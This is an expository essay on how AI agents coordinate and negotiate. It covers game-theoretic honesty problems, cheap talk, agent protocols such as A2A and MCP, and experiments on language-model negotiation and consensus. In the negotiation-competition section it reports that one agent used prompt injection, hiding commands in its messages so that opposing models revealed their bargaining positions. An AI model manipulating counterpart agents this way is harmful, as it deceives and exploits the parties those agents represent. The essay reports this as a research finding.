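Suppose neither grower knows exactly how much heating is worth to Ada. The true value is 6, and each has a separate estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. By default, each grower does their part of whichever plan has the higher total payoff by their own estimate. Ventilating and heating both have a true total of 10, so a grower who overestimates heating's value to Ada prefers heating, and one who underestimates it prefers ventilating.

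| Ada's estimate | Ben's estimate | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too high | Ada insists, Ben gives way | Heating |
| Too low | Too low | Ada gives way, Ben insists | Ventilating |
| Too high | Too low | Both insist | Dead crop |
| Too low | Too high | Both give way | Late start |

If the errors are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4. The growers therefore collide a quarter of the time, as in Clifton's game, even though both are trying to maximise their combined payoff. Each gets an average of (6 + 4 + 0 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3.25, compared with 5 from a coin toss.

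### The price of honesty

If Ada and Ben average their estimates before acting, they use the same number and can't collide. But Ada can make heating more likely by adding to her estimate, and Ben can make it less likely by subtracting from his. Clifton's agents therefore refuse to combine reports that are too far apart, because a large gap is evidence that someone has lied. When they refuse, both agents lose the benefit of coordinating.

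Honest estimates are sometimes far apart, so a strict cutoff also blocks some agreements between honest agents. The next table shows this for the greenhouse game when Ben is honest and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5.

| Largest gap allowed | Honest talks that fail | Ada's average payoff if honest | Ada's average payoff if she adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
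| 4 | Almost none | 5.00 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 16% | 4.49 | 4.44 |

With the loose cutoff, Ada gains by lying, because adding 0.5 to her report raises the chance of heating from 50% to 76% with almost no risk that Ben will reject it. With the strict cutoff, the same lie leaves her slightly worse off, but two honest growers now get only 4.49 each. Ada would still get more, 4.54, by adding one sixth, so the strict cutoff limits how much she lies without making her fully honest.

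Clifton ran 1,000 simulated games with the noise level, σ, set at 0.5. The agents' developers, or principals, chose whether their agents would distort reports by 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ. Agents combined their reports only if the reports were less than 8σ apart, a cutoff Clifton found by trial and error. Only one pair of distortions was an equilibrium.

This cutoff probably did little to keep the agents honest. If σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, two honest reports would be at least 8σ apart less than once in ten million games. Even with the largest distortions on both sides, the reports would be that far apart only about once in 90,000 games. In the greenhouse game, both developers would therefore choose the largest distortion. The distortions would cancel in the average, and each grower would again expect 5.

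Agents can therefore avoid collisions without being honest, as long as they can all lie by the same amount. If Ada could add 2 and Ben could subtract only 0.5, they would nearly always heat. Clifton calls his set-up "a massive idealization" and expects real training to adjust the cutoff too.

### What cheap talk can convey

Reports in this procedure are cheap talk, because sending one has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects both. The sender reveals only a range that contains the true value, and the range can be narrower when the two want more similar outcomes.

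In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives a formula for these ranges in a simple case. Suppose Ada knows how cold the night will be, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and Ben sets the heater on the same scale. He wants the setting to match the cold, while she wants it 0.1 higher for her seedlings. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one they prefer.

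If Ben believed exact figures from Ada, she would exaggerate each one by 0.1. But she can truthfully tell him whether the cold is below or above 0.3, and he then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the cold is exactly 0.3, she wants a setting of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both of his settings. She therefore prefers the lower setting on milder nights and the higher one on colder nights, so she has no reason to lie.

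If Ada wants only 0.05 more heat than Ben, she can distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If she wants at least 0.25 more, she can't credibly tell him anything. Every such game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which Ben ignores Ada's messages and she therefore has no reason to make them informative.

The same reasoning shows which of Ben's claims Ada can believe in the cost dispute. Suppose only Ben knows the chance that heating will work, and Ada will choose the plan. Ben buys the fuel, so he prefers heating only if the chance is above 0.8, while Ada prefers it whenever the chance is above 0.4. If Ben recommends heating, Ada can believe him, because he wouldn't offer to buy fuel otherwise. If he says heating won't work, she learns only that the chance is below 0.8.

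Cheap talk conveys no information when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. Messages become partly informative again if sending them reduces some types' payoffs slightly more than others'.

A decision-maker can learn more by asking two experts who know the same thing. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), the decision-maker follows the experts' reports if they match and otherwise takes an action that punishes both experts. Both see the same result, so a mismatch shows that at least one has lied. Clifton's procedure also punishes both agents for a mismatch, but his agents see different noisy data, so it may punish two honest agents.

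### Evidence that an agent can hide but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose Ben has a log of past heating tests, which he can hide but not alter. If the log shows that heating fails, he will share it with Ada. If she knows the log exists and he doesn't share it, she can infer that heating works.

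Economists call this the unravelling argument, and it also applies when there are many possible results. Ben would reveal the result that suits him best, so Ada assumes that a hidden result is less favourable to him. He is then better off revealing the next most favourable result too, and so on, until only the least favourable remains hidden.

The argument fails if Ada doesn't know whether Ben has a log. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that he has one, and heating is equally likely to work or fail whether or not he does. He stays silent if he has no log (probability 0.5) or if the log shows that heating works (0.25). After his silence, the probability that heating works is therefore (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. If the chance that he has a log were 0.9, this probability would be about 0.91.

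*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies this problem for an arbitrator who sets compensation using verifiable submissions from two sides. The arbitrator can check what each side submits but not what it knows. Shin derives a decision rule that depends on how well informed each side is likely to be, so a side that probably has good records should do worse by submitting nothing.

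*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested theories of this kind on people in a laboratory. In theory, binding senders to a plan for what they will reveal has opposite effects depending on whether the information is verifiable. The participants broadly behaved this way, though not all did.

### Checking, scoring and inspecting models

Ada could instead compare Ben's predictions with what happens later and trust him less if he predicts badly. This works only if the two deal with each other again and observe the outcome he predicted. If his lie leads them to ventilate, they never find out what heating would have done. Even if they heat, one result is only weak evidence of whether he lied, because a dead crop has a probability of 0.7 under his false model and 0.4 under the true one.

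They could also agree in advance to use whichever probability best fits the data they have both seen, as Clifton suggests for choosing a common prior. If they have both seen crops survive on six of ten heated nights, they use 0.6 whatever Ben says. This method needs plenty of shared data, which they might have for heaters but not for a threat that nobody has made before.

A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster for inaccurate probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the crop survives and 0 if it dies. If Ben believes that heating gives the crop a 0.6 chance of surviving and says so, his expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he says 0.4, it rises to 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28. Any forecast other than 0.6 has a higher expected penalty than 0.24.

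The penalty has to outweigh what Ben gains from the lie. He needs to claim slightly less than 0.4 to make Ada prefer ventilating, which is worth 1 more to him than a coin toss. The lie adds about 0.04 to his expected score, so they would have to multiply the score by about 25 to offset that gain. The largest possible penalty would then be 25, but the whole crop is worth only 10.

Ben's forecast for heating also gets no score if they ventilate. They could heat on one randomly chosen night in ten, whatever they believed, and score his forecasts only on those nights. But the penalty would then need to be roughly ten times larger again. Scoring rules also need someone to enforce the penalties, and they fail if the forecaster can influence the result. For example, Ben could claim that heating won't work and then leave the burner's valve half shut.

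Agents that are computer programs can also inspect each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) describes a program by the economist R. Preston McAfee for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. McAfee's program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, neither can gain by changing it, because the other program would detect the change and betray them.

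Inspection could also reveal whether an agent believes its own report, but only if the agent runs the code it shows and has an explicit model, which agents built on language models lack. Clifton's procedure also needs an explicit model, and he suggests using tools that infer one from an agent's behaviour. An agent's principal may refuse inspection because it would reveal secrets, such as the worst deal the agent would accept. And if Ben believes a false model, inspection will confirm only that he believes it.

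### Clifton's doubts

Clifton lists several ways in which his procedure could fail or make matters worse. The agreed model may lead to conflict, since agents may fight in equilibrium if they have private information about their strength or can't commit to keeping a deal. The agents may also agree on a mistake. In Clifton's example, agents who underestimate the chance of a false alarm about a nuclear attack may agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers because a launch is very unlikely under their shared model.

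Clifton also worries about what agents would learn from the training. The procedure requires them to specify a model of the world and a utility function, which may teach them to maximise expected utility. If they carry this habit into other situations, they may pursue a badly chosen goal more relentlessly. An agent designed to consider only immediate results might start planning far ahead. Clifton wants any version of the procedure to preserve such safety properties.

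Finally, the developers have to agree on the procedure, including how to combine reports, when to reject them and which solution to apply. A shared model doesn't settle these questions. Two programs that agree on every payoff in the planting negotiation and maximise the total could still choose different packages, because two of the packages tie. Developers therefore face the choice among equilibria again when they choose their agents' rules, and the agents' priors may differ as well.

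Experiments have already produced this kind of failure. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that researchers usually test learning agents in environments with one cooperative outcome that suits everyone, while many real situations have several and the agents prefer different ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that in a game of the second kind, two players trained separately with a learning algorithm called LOLA often reached outcomes that were worse than necessary for both. This didn't happen in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As a partial solution, the Center's researchers had agents learn a separate policy for each of several bargaining solutions and then negotiate over which solution to use.

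In 2021, Clifton wrote that researchers didn't yet understand collaborative game specification well enough to say with confidence how promising it was. Nobody appears to have published a test or extension of it since. Clifton has continued to work on related problems, and wrote a paper with Anthony DiGiovanni on agents that reveal private information conditionally.

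## Which protocols carry goals and models between today's AI agents?

Clifton's procedure begins with each agent reporting its model to the other. The agents need a message format both can read, and they have to mean the same thing by the words in it. If Ada and Ben use "humidity" for different quantities, even an honest message that arrives intact can mislead.

### Early message languages

In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, other agents send bids, and the manager awards the task to one of them. Suppose Ada needs someone to mend the burner before dark. She announces the job, two repair agents bid £60 and £75, and she hires the cheaper one. The protocol has no message for proposing a different goal.

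Two later languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, could carry more. FIPA-ACL came from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 newer protocols, both languages let agents exchange beliefs, intentions, commitments and queries in logical notation. Each message had a performative, a label for what the sender was doing, such as informing, requesting or proposing. Ben's agent could therefore mark "frost is coming" as information and "let's heat" as a proposal.

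FIPA messages also had an ":ontology" field that named the vocabulary in use. An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* that the field was only a label. If Ada's messages named one ontology and Ben knew only another, they had no way within the language to match the two. Someone had to give both agents the same ontology in advance. Yuan and colleagues say this dependence on hand-made ontologies is one reason such languages were hard to use on a large scale.

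### Negotiating the meaning of a word

*Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (Burato, Cristani and Viganò, 2011) treats the missing step as a negotiation in which agents propose definitions instead of prices or plans. An agent's stubborn knowledge is the broadest definition it will accept, and its flexible knowledge consists of the narrower definitions it is willing to propose.

One example is the word "vehicle". Alice's broadest definition covers anything with two, three, four or six wheels, some means of steering, and a motor, pedals or a tow bar. She would also accept a definition that fits only cars or only bicycles. Bob's definition doesn't mention tow bars, perhaps because he doesn't know what they are or doesn't think they matter, so he and Alice may disagree about trailers.

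An agent can change its proposal by weakening it, so that the definition covers more cases, or by switching to a different definition. Once it has weakened its proposal to the broadest definition it will accept, it can only repeat itself.

Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed to heat the greenhouse on every "cold night" and now have to define the term. Ada currently proposes nights when the temperature falls below 0°C. The broadest definition she will accept is nights when it falls below 4°C. The table shows how she would classify five proposals from Ben.

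| Ben's definition | How it compares with Ada's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below 2°C | Covers all the nights in her proposal and stays within her limit | She accepts |
| Falls below 6°C | Goes beyond her limit | "Call-away": the talks end |
| Never falls below 5°C | Contradicts her limit | Absolute disagreement |
| Lowest temperature is between 1°C and 3°C | Within her limit, but contradicts her proposal | Essence disagreement |
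| Falls below 4°C under a clear sky | Overlaps with her proposal, but neither covers the other | Compatibility |

Burato and colleagues suggest that Ada should usually weaken her proposal if there is compatibility, and switch to a different definition if there is essence disagreement. With more than two agents, one runs the talks like an auctioneer. The talks succeed when all the agents, or a number fixed in advance, make the same proposal.

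The account assumes that the agents start with enough shared vocabulary to translate each other's symbols into their own. Ada has to understand "below 4°C under a clear sky" before she can compare it with her definition.

Burato and colleagues also don't specify how an agent chooses its next proposal, although that choice can affect more than the definition. If Ben buys the fuel, a narrow definition of "cold night" saves him money, so he would have a reason to hold out for it. The growers would then be bargaining over costs while appearing to discuss a definition.

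### What A2A and MCP standardise

Two open standards now connect many agents built on language models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both since August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

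Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that A2A standardises four objects:

- An agent card describes who an agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a current state.
- A message contains text, raw data, a web link or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produced.

Suppose Ada's agent asks a heating company's agent to keep the greenhouse above 5°C tonight. The company's agent can reject the task or start working on it. If it needs to know the type of fuel, it sets the task's state to "input required" and waits for an answer. If the burner breaks, the agent sets the state to "failed".

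That last report resembles the one an agent must give its teammates under a joint persistent goal, but the heating company is closer to a contractor in Grosz and Kraus's account than to a member of the team. A2A's four objects let one agent delegate work to another. They don't include a group goal with commitments on both sides or an offer that the other agent can counter, so agents have to bargain in ordinary messages.

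The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the word "negotiate" only for choosing between text, files and structured data. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes plans for interoperability, agent registries, testing and security.

A2A also treats every agent as opaque. The agent that assigns a task doesn't see the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the assigning agent needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. This suits a company that wants to keep its methods private, but it doesn't help Ada and Ben in the model dispute, because each would need to see how the other's model connects heating with the crop's survival. An agent could send a causal model as structured data, but the developers on both sides would first have to agree on a format.

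In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server publishes a list of tools and the inputs each one needs, and an agent calls the tools it wants. The July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed the opening handshake and sessions, and every request now carries the protocol version and the sender's identity and capabilities. If a tool lacks a value or needs confirmation, the server replies that it needs input, and the agent repeats the call with the answer attached. A server that has to remember something between calls can give the agent a reference to send back. Anything two parties have agreed about their terms therefore has to be sent with the requests or stored in their own software.

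Yuan and colleagues rated the 18 protocols on three functions that concern meaning: clarifying requests, maintaining a shared context and verifying that an action matches what the sender intended. They gave A2A full marks for the first two and partial marks for the third, and found little or no support for any in MCP. MCP's clarification rating looks too low for the current version, in which a server can ask for a missing value.

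Fleming and colleagues are more critical of A2A, saying that it leaves meaning unmanaged. The disagreement may be about what counts as support. A2A lets Ben's agent ask which kind of humidity Ada means, but the agent first has to notice that the word is ambiguous.

### A layer for shared meaning

Fleming and colleagues, who work at the network company Cisco, want the protocol to detect such ambiguities. They propose two layers on top of the web's existing protocols. The lower layer would standardise message formats and performatives, including "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter-propose", which agents could use to make alternating offers. The upper layer, called the semantic layer, would give agents a shared context, meaning a machine-readable definition of the terms and parameters in their messages.

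It works in three steps before the agents start on the task:

1. In the handshake, one agent lists the shared contexts it supports, each with a version number. The other selects one that it also supports, and the first agent locks the choice.
2. In grounding, the semantic layer matches each part of a request to a parameter in the shared context.
3. If a parameter is missing or could have several values, the semantic layer sends a query about that parameter.

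A traveller in Los Angeles might want a flight to New York next Tuesday. The travel context requires codes for the two airports and a date. The semantic layer can fill in the departure airport and the date, but New York has more than one airport. The layer therefore sends a query naming the destination code as the ambiguous parameter and "New York" as its value. Without this step, the booking agent might assume JFK and buy the wrong ticket.

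A greenhouse context could define "humidity" as relative humidity in per cent, which would keep Ada and Ben from merging equations about two different quantities. But shared definitions wouldn't settle whether mould or frost is the greater danger.

The handshake creates a session that both agents can reuse. MCP recently removed sessions so that any server can answer any request. In an MCP version of the semantic layer, each request would therefore probably have to identify the shared context.

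In the current version of the paper, Fleming and colleagues tested grounding and queries on two collections of requests. AmbigNQ has 1,172 general-knowledge questions with several readings and 830 with only one. The other collection has 330 flight bookings, 57 of which count as ambiguous because they don't specify which of eight airlines to use. The researchers compared three methods, running each with Claude Sonnet and with Gemma, a weaker model. The first agent had to guess, the second could ask a question in its own words, and the third used the semantic layer. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous requests that each method handled correctly.

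| Requests and model | Guess | Ask freely | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

With the semantic layer, Claude Sonnet rose from 0% to 72% on flights, but it already reached 67% when it could ask questions freely. The 5-point difference is about three of the 57 bookings. The saving in computation is clearer, since the semantic layer needed one language model call per ambiguous booking and asking freely needed almost three. On ambiguous questions, however, the semantic layer needed more calls than asking freely, 2 compared with 1.1.

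The semantic layer also raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the bookings without this ambiguity from 23% to 66%, so the flight results reflect more than the choice of airline. On questions with only one reading, the semantic layer scored 69%, no better than guessing, while asking freely scored 73%.

Fleming and colleagues then checked whether the shared context mattered or whether any extra exchange would have helped as much. They kept the procedure but removed the lists of possible values, and tested Claude Sonnet on the flights and a sample of 300 questions. Accuracy fell from 51% to 35% on the ambiguous questions, close to the 33% for guessing, but stayed at 72% on the ambiguous flights.

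Their explanation is that anyone can notice that a booking doesn't name an airline, but recognising the possible readings of an open question takes knowledge of the subject. The lists supplied that knowledge, but someone has to write them before the agents talk. If the people who write a greenhouse context don't realise that growers use "humidity" in two ways, the semantic layer might not send a query about it.

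The test was also easier than a real exchange between agents because a program with access to the correct answers replied to every query. Another agent might misunderstand the query, not know the answer or gain from giving a false one. Fleming and colleagues ran each test once, didn't measure statistical significance and left malicious messages out of scope. They also didn't test the handshake.

Fleming and colleagues also propose consensus functions for large groups, such as voting or spreading a proposed change until enough agents accept it. These functions come closest to settling a disagreement over goals, but the team didn't test them.

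### Saying what would change a decision

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents exchange both their decisions and "sensitivities", messages that describe how a decision would change if stated conditions changed. In the paper's example, a company in a supply chain orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10% and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

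Each agent also keeps coordination variables, such as a target for how much stock to hold. A round of the protocol has up to four steps:

1. The agent receives its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision, based on its coordination variables and private constraints, and writes its own sensitivity.
3. It combines the neighbours' sensitivities and adjusts its coordination variables.
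4. If the whole group needs a common value, such as a price, everyone adopts the median of the agents' values.

The rule for the third step is

new value = old value − step size × combined signal.

Suppose a wholesaler has a target stock of 200 units and expects demand to rise by 10%. The retailer's sensitivity therefore implies 15 more units, while the distributor's implies 5 fewer because its deliveries are getting faster. The rule subtracts the signal, so an increase counts as negative. If the wholesaler averages the two, the signal is (−15 + 5) ÷ 2 = −5. With a step size of 0.4, its new target for the next round is 200 − 0.4 × (−5) = 202 units.

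Averaging is one way to combine the signals. Another is to write the sensitivities in ordinary language and have a language model read them and propose the adjustment. The sensitivities can then include remarks such as "the current spike seems temporary", which would be hard to express as a number.

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, running 3 to 5 trials of each set-up. In the comparison groups, the agents sent one another their decisions with free-text explanations. Chopra and colleagues call this baseline "A2A", but it represents a style of communication, not the current A2A standard.

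The first simulation was the Beer Game, which has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer in a line. Each sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, and deliveries take time. When customers buy more, the retailer orders extra to rebuild its stock. The wholesaler sees this larger jump and adds its own extra, so the swings grow along the chain. Customer demand doubled in round 4 of 20. The total cost was $7,300 with free-text explanations and $4,251 with the Ripple Effect Protocol, or 41.8% less. Orders settled within 3 or 4 rounds with the protocol, instead of more than 10. When the agents combined their sensitivities as numbers instead of text, the cost was $4,680.

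In the second simulation, Fishbanks, companies shared a fishing ground and each tried to maximise its own profit. The paper describes a set-up with 5 to 8 agents and 20 rounds, but the reported results are for 12 companies over 8 seasons, averaged over five trials. With the protocol, the sustainability score was 25.2% higher and the measure of the fish population's health 28.9% higher. The companies also avoided the 2.5% loss that the comparison group suffered. Chopra and colleagues call the outcome a win-win, but the fish stock still eventually collapsed, although the protocol kept it above the level needed for survival for two more seasons.

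In the third simulation, 20 agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on a time and price for seeing a film. With the protocol, 70% to 75% of them agreed. This took 4 rounds when all the agents could communicate directly, 6 when 30% of the connections were missing and 9 when 60% were missing. The comparison group never got above 35%, even with every connection in place. Chopra and colleagues also report that the protocol still works with 200 agents, while the comparison method fails with more than 20.

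The experiments don't show that the sensitivities caused all of these large differences. Agents using the protocol also had coordination variables and a rule for updating them, whereas free-text messages couldn't update such variables. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same variables and let only one group send sensitivities. More capable models might also infer from a free-text explanation what would change another agent's mind, in which case a separate message would add less.

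Chopra and colleagues assume that agents cooperate and leave false sensitivities to future work. This assumption matters most in Fishbanks, where a company could promise to keep its fleet small if the others did the same, then send out every boat. The receiver usually can't detect a false sensitivity, because it can't check what the sender would have done under other conditions.

Honest statements about what would change their decisions could still help Ada and Ben tell their two disputes apart. In the model dispute, Ben might say that he would ventilate if the forecast were 5 degrees warmer. That points to a belief about frost, so Ada would know to look for evidence. In the cost dispute, he might say that he would heat if Ada paid for the fuel. That points to a cost, so she would know to offer a deal.

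But a sensitivity is less than a causal model of the world, because it describes only how an agent would respond to a change. If Ben says he would ventilate on a warmer night, Ada can predict his choice, but she can't calculate the effect of do(heater = on). He might ventilate because he thinks warmth makes frost less likely, or because he thinks it makes mould more likely. She would need his equations, or at least the kind of reasons agents exchange in argumentation-based negotiation, to find out which he meant and whether he was right.

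### The Internet of Cognition

*Scaling Out Superintelligence* (Pandey, 2026), a white paper from Cisco's Outshift division, argues that today's agents can exchange messages but can't think together. It proposes a more complete solution, an "Internet of Cognition" with three parts. Cognition state protocols would let agents align their goals. A cognition fabric would store what the agents know, under rules set by the organisations involved. Cognition engines would help them reason and enforce limits on cost, security and legal compliance.

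In Pandey's main example, agents from two companies plan a satellite network with a human architect. One agent knows how to configure networks and communicates in English, while the other knows the security rules of a company in Japan and communicates in Japanese. The architect decides on business priorities. He says the protocols would let them "negotiate common goals despite language and regulatory differences", and the fabric would reconcile what the two companies know.

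The example is imagined, and the white paper has no message formats, bargaining rules or test results. Pandey lists negotiation as one of the protocols' five functions, alongside grounding, discovery, resolution and coordination. He doesn't say what happens if the agents can't agree, or how they would divide the gains if they did, which are the questions Nash and Rubinstein addressed.

It also comes from a vendor, Cisco, which sells networks and would benefit if companies decided their agents needed more network infrastructure. Pandey is also an author of the papers on the semantic layer and the Ripple Effect Protocol, as is his colleague Luca Muscariello, so the three proposals don't independently support one another.

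The protocols would let agents exchange information in three grades of detail.

| Grade | What the agents send | Intended use | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | The numbers inside a neural network as it processes a problem | Models in the same local cluster | Very little without special tools |
| Compressed | A smaller set of features extracted from those numbers | Connections with limited capacity | Little more, because the features need not correspond to words |
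| Semantic | Symbols, labels or formal logic | Agents from different vendors, and people | The stated terms and reasons |

The last column is partly an inference from what the agents would send. Pandey describes only the semantic grade as auditable by people, and recommends it for top-level agreements and decisions, so an agreement about which goal to pursue would use that grade. In the greenhouse, Ada and Ben could read "heat tonight, because frost is more likely than mould" and compare it with the forecast, which they couldn't do with thousands of numbers from inside a neural network.

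A readable message can still leave out what led to the decision. Turning a network's internal state into a few symbols discards most of the detail, and many different states could produce the same sentence. Causal abstraction requires the simpler version to preserve the effects of interventions, but the white paper doesn't. Suppose the growers' agents exchange latent states, settle on heating and then write the sentence about frost. Ada and Ben could check whether frost was likely, but not whether the agents would have chosen to ventilate if frost had been unlikely.

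## How well do language-model agents reach such agreements?

A protocol lets agents exchange offers and facts, but they still have to use it well. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly test one ability at a time. Some have agents with fixed interests bargain, some have a group agree on a single value, and some split the facts needed for a decision among several agents.

### Striking a deal

MIT researchers held a negotiation competition in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by 253 participants. (Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that the published version covers more than 180,000.) All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. They bargained over a chair, where only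 the price mattered, and over a rental contract and a job offer, where both sides could gain by conceding on one issue in return for a better deal on another.

A second model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often and earned more points in the rental and job talks, but they earned fewer points than colder agents in the talks that ended in a deal. Their higher deal rate more than made up for this because a failed negotiation is worth so little. For example, if failed talks are worth 0, an agent that gets 5 points from 80% of its talks averages 4 points, while one that gets 6 points from 60% averages 3.6. Dominant agents took more from the deals they made but created less value with their partners.

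These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

Before making an offer, the overall winner worked through its own goals, the prices it could accept and what the other side probably wanted, and it kept this analysis from its opponent. It reached agreement in 81% of its talks and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make other models reveal their bargaining positions, which can let an agent offer the least its partner will accept. Its opponents rated it among the worst agents in the competition to deal with.

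Stronger models can negotiate as well as people. *PieArena* uses cases from business-school negotiation courses, and a representative frontier model did at least as well as trained students. The paper also tested prompting based on shared intentionality, the idea that partners act on a goal they hold jointly. The prompting helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones much less.

Matching people is a modest standard, because people often miss good deals. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up negotiations in which they could check every possible deal. Each negotiation covered five issues with five settings apiece, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 packages. On one issue, both sides wanted the same setting and only had to notice that they agreed. Models from two families negotiated in 160 pairs and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. The next table compares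 their deals with the average of all packages both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Average acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best setting on the issue where both agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Only the difference in joint value is statistically distinguishable from zero. Pareto optimality is a strict test here, since one poor setting on a minor issue is enough to fail it. The agents also missed the shared interest in three deals out of four, which is a more serious failure. It is like Ada and Ben agreeing to leave the greenhouse door broken when both want it mended. Allowing agents to misrepresent their priorities made little difference. Agents told to be honest lost 19.5% of the joint value, and those allowed to mislead lost 21.6%.

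The agents had a poor idea of what their partners wanted. After the talks, they correctly named their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A model that had only read the transcript did about as well. Li, Chen and colleagues then gave readers the same transcript but changed the readers' own payoffs. The readers were right 66.6% of the time when their priorities matched the partner's and 51.6% when their priorities were the reverse, so they were partly assuming that the partner shared their priorities. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

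Newer models show the same weakness in a different test. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks, such as renting a flat or ordering food. A lower price only moves money from seller to buyer, but terms such as the length of a lease can add value if one side cares about them more. The agents could see pictures of the product and had to work out the other side's preferences from the conversation. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This score isn't the percentage of value captured, because it also counts whether a deal is valid and how quickly the agents reach it. Average scores were 5.7 points lower in larger markets than in tasks with one buyer and one seller.

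### Settling on one value

Bargaining tests can't separate an inability to agree from a conflict of interest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) removed the conflict by giving each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent announced a number with a justification, saw everyone else's, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers.

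In 600 runs with no saboteurs, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in only 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts. Adding a warning to Qwen3-14B's instructions that saboteurs might be present, although none were, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

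With a simple rule, such as adopting the lowest number announced in the first round, the agents would all have held the same number in the second. They had no such rule, so each had to guess which number the others would move to.

When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, even one made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs mostly stopped the group from finishing and rarely got it to accept a bad number.

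Computer scientists proved long ago that a group can agree if fewer than a third of its members are saboteurs, so four agents can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the number of saboteurs is well within this limit. Adding a classical filter, a fixed rule that discards extreme values before an agent updates its own, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other and improved it in some sparser networks.

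Qwen3-8B and 14B are small models from 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's strongest models fail. The filters also work on numbers, so Ada and Ben can't use them when one wants to heat and the other wants to ventilate, because those options have no extremes to discard and no value halfway between them.

### Making cooperation pay

Once agents have a plan, some of them may gain by abandoning it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a post about ways to prevent this. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, describes CoopEval, an experiment in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in games where everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player may be tempted not to. A group scores 0 if it does as badly as if everyone had acted selfishly, and 1 if it reaches the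 cooperative outcome.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents meet once | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, so they can respond to past behaviour | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | New partners see an agent's own recent interactions | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | They also see how its former partners behaved, and those partners' partners | 0.227 |
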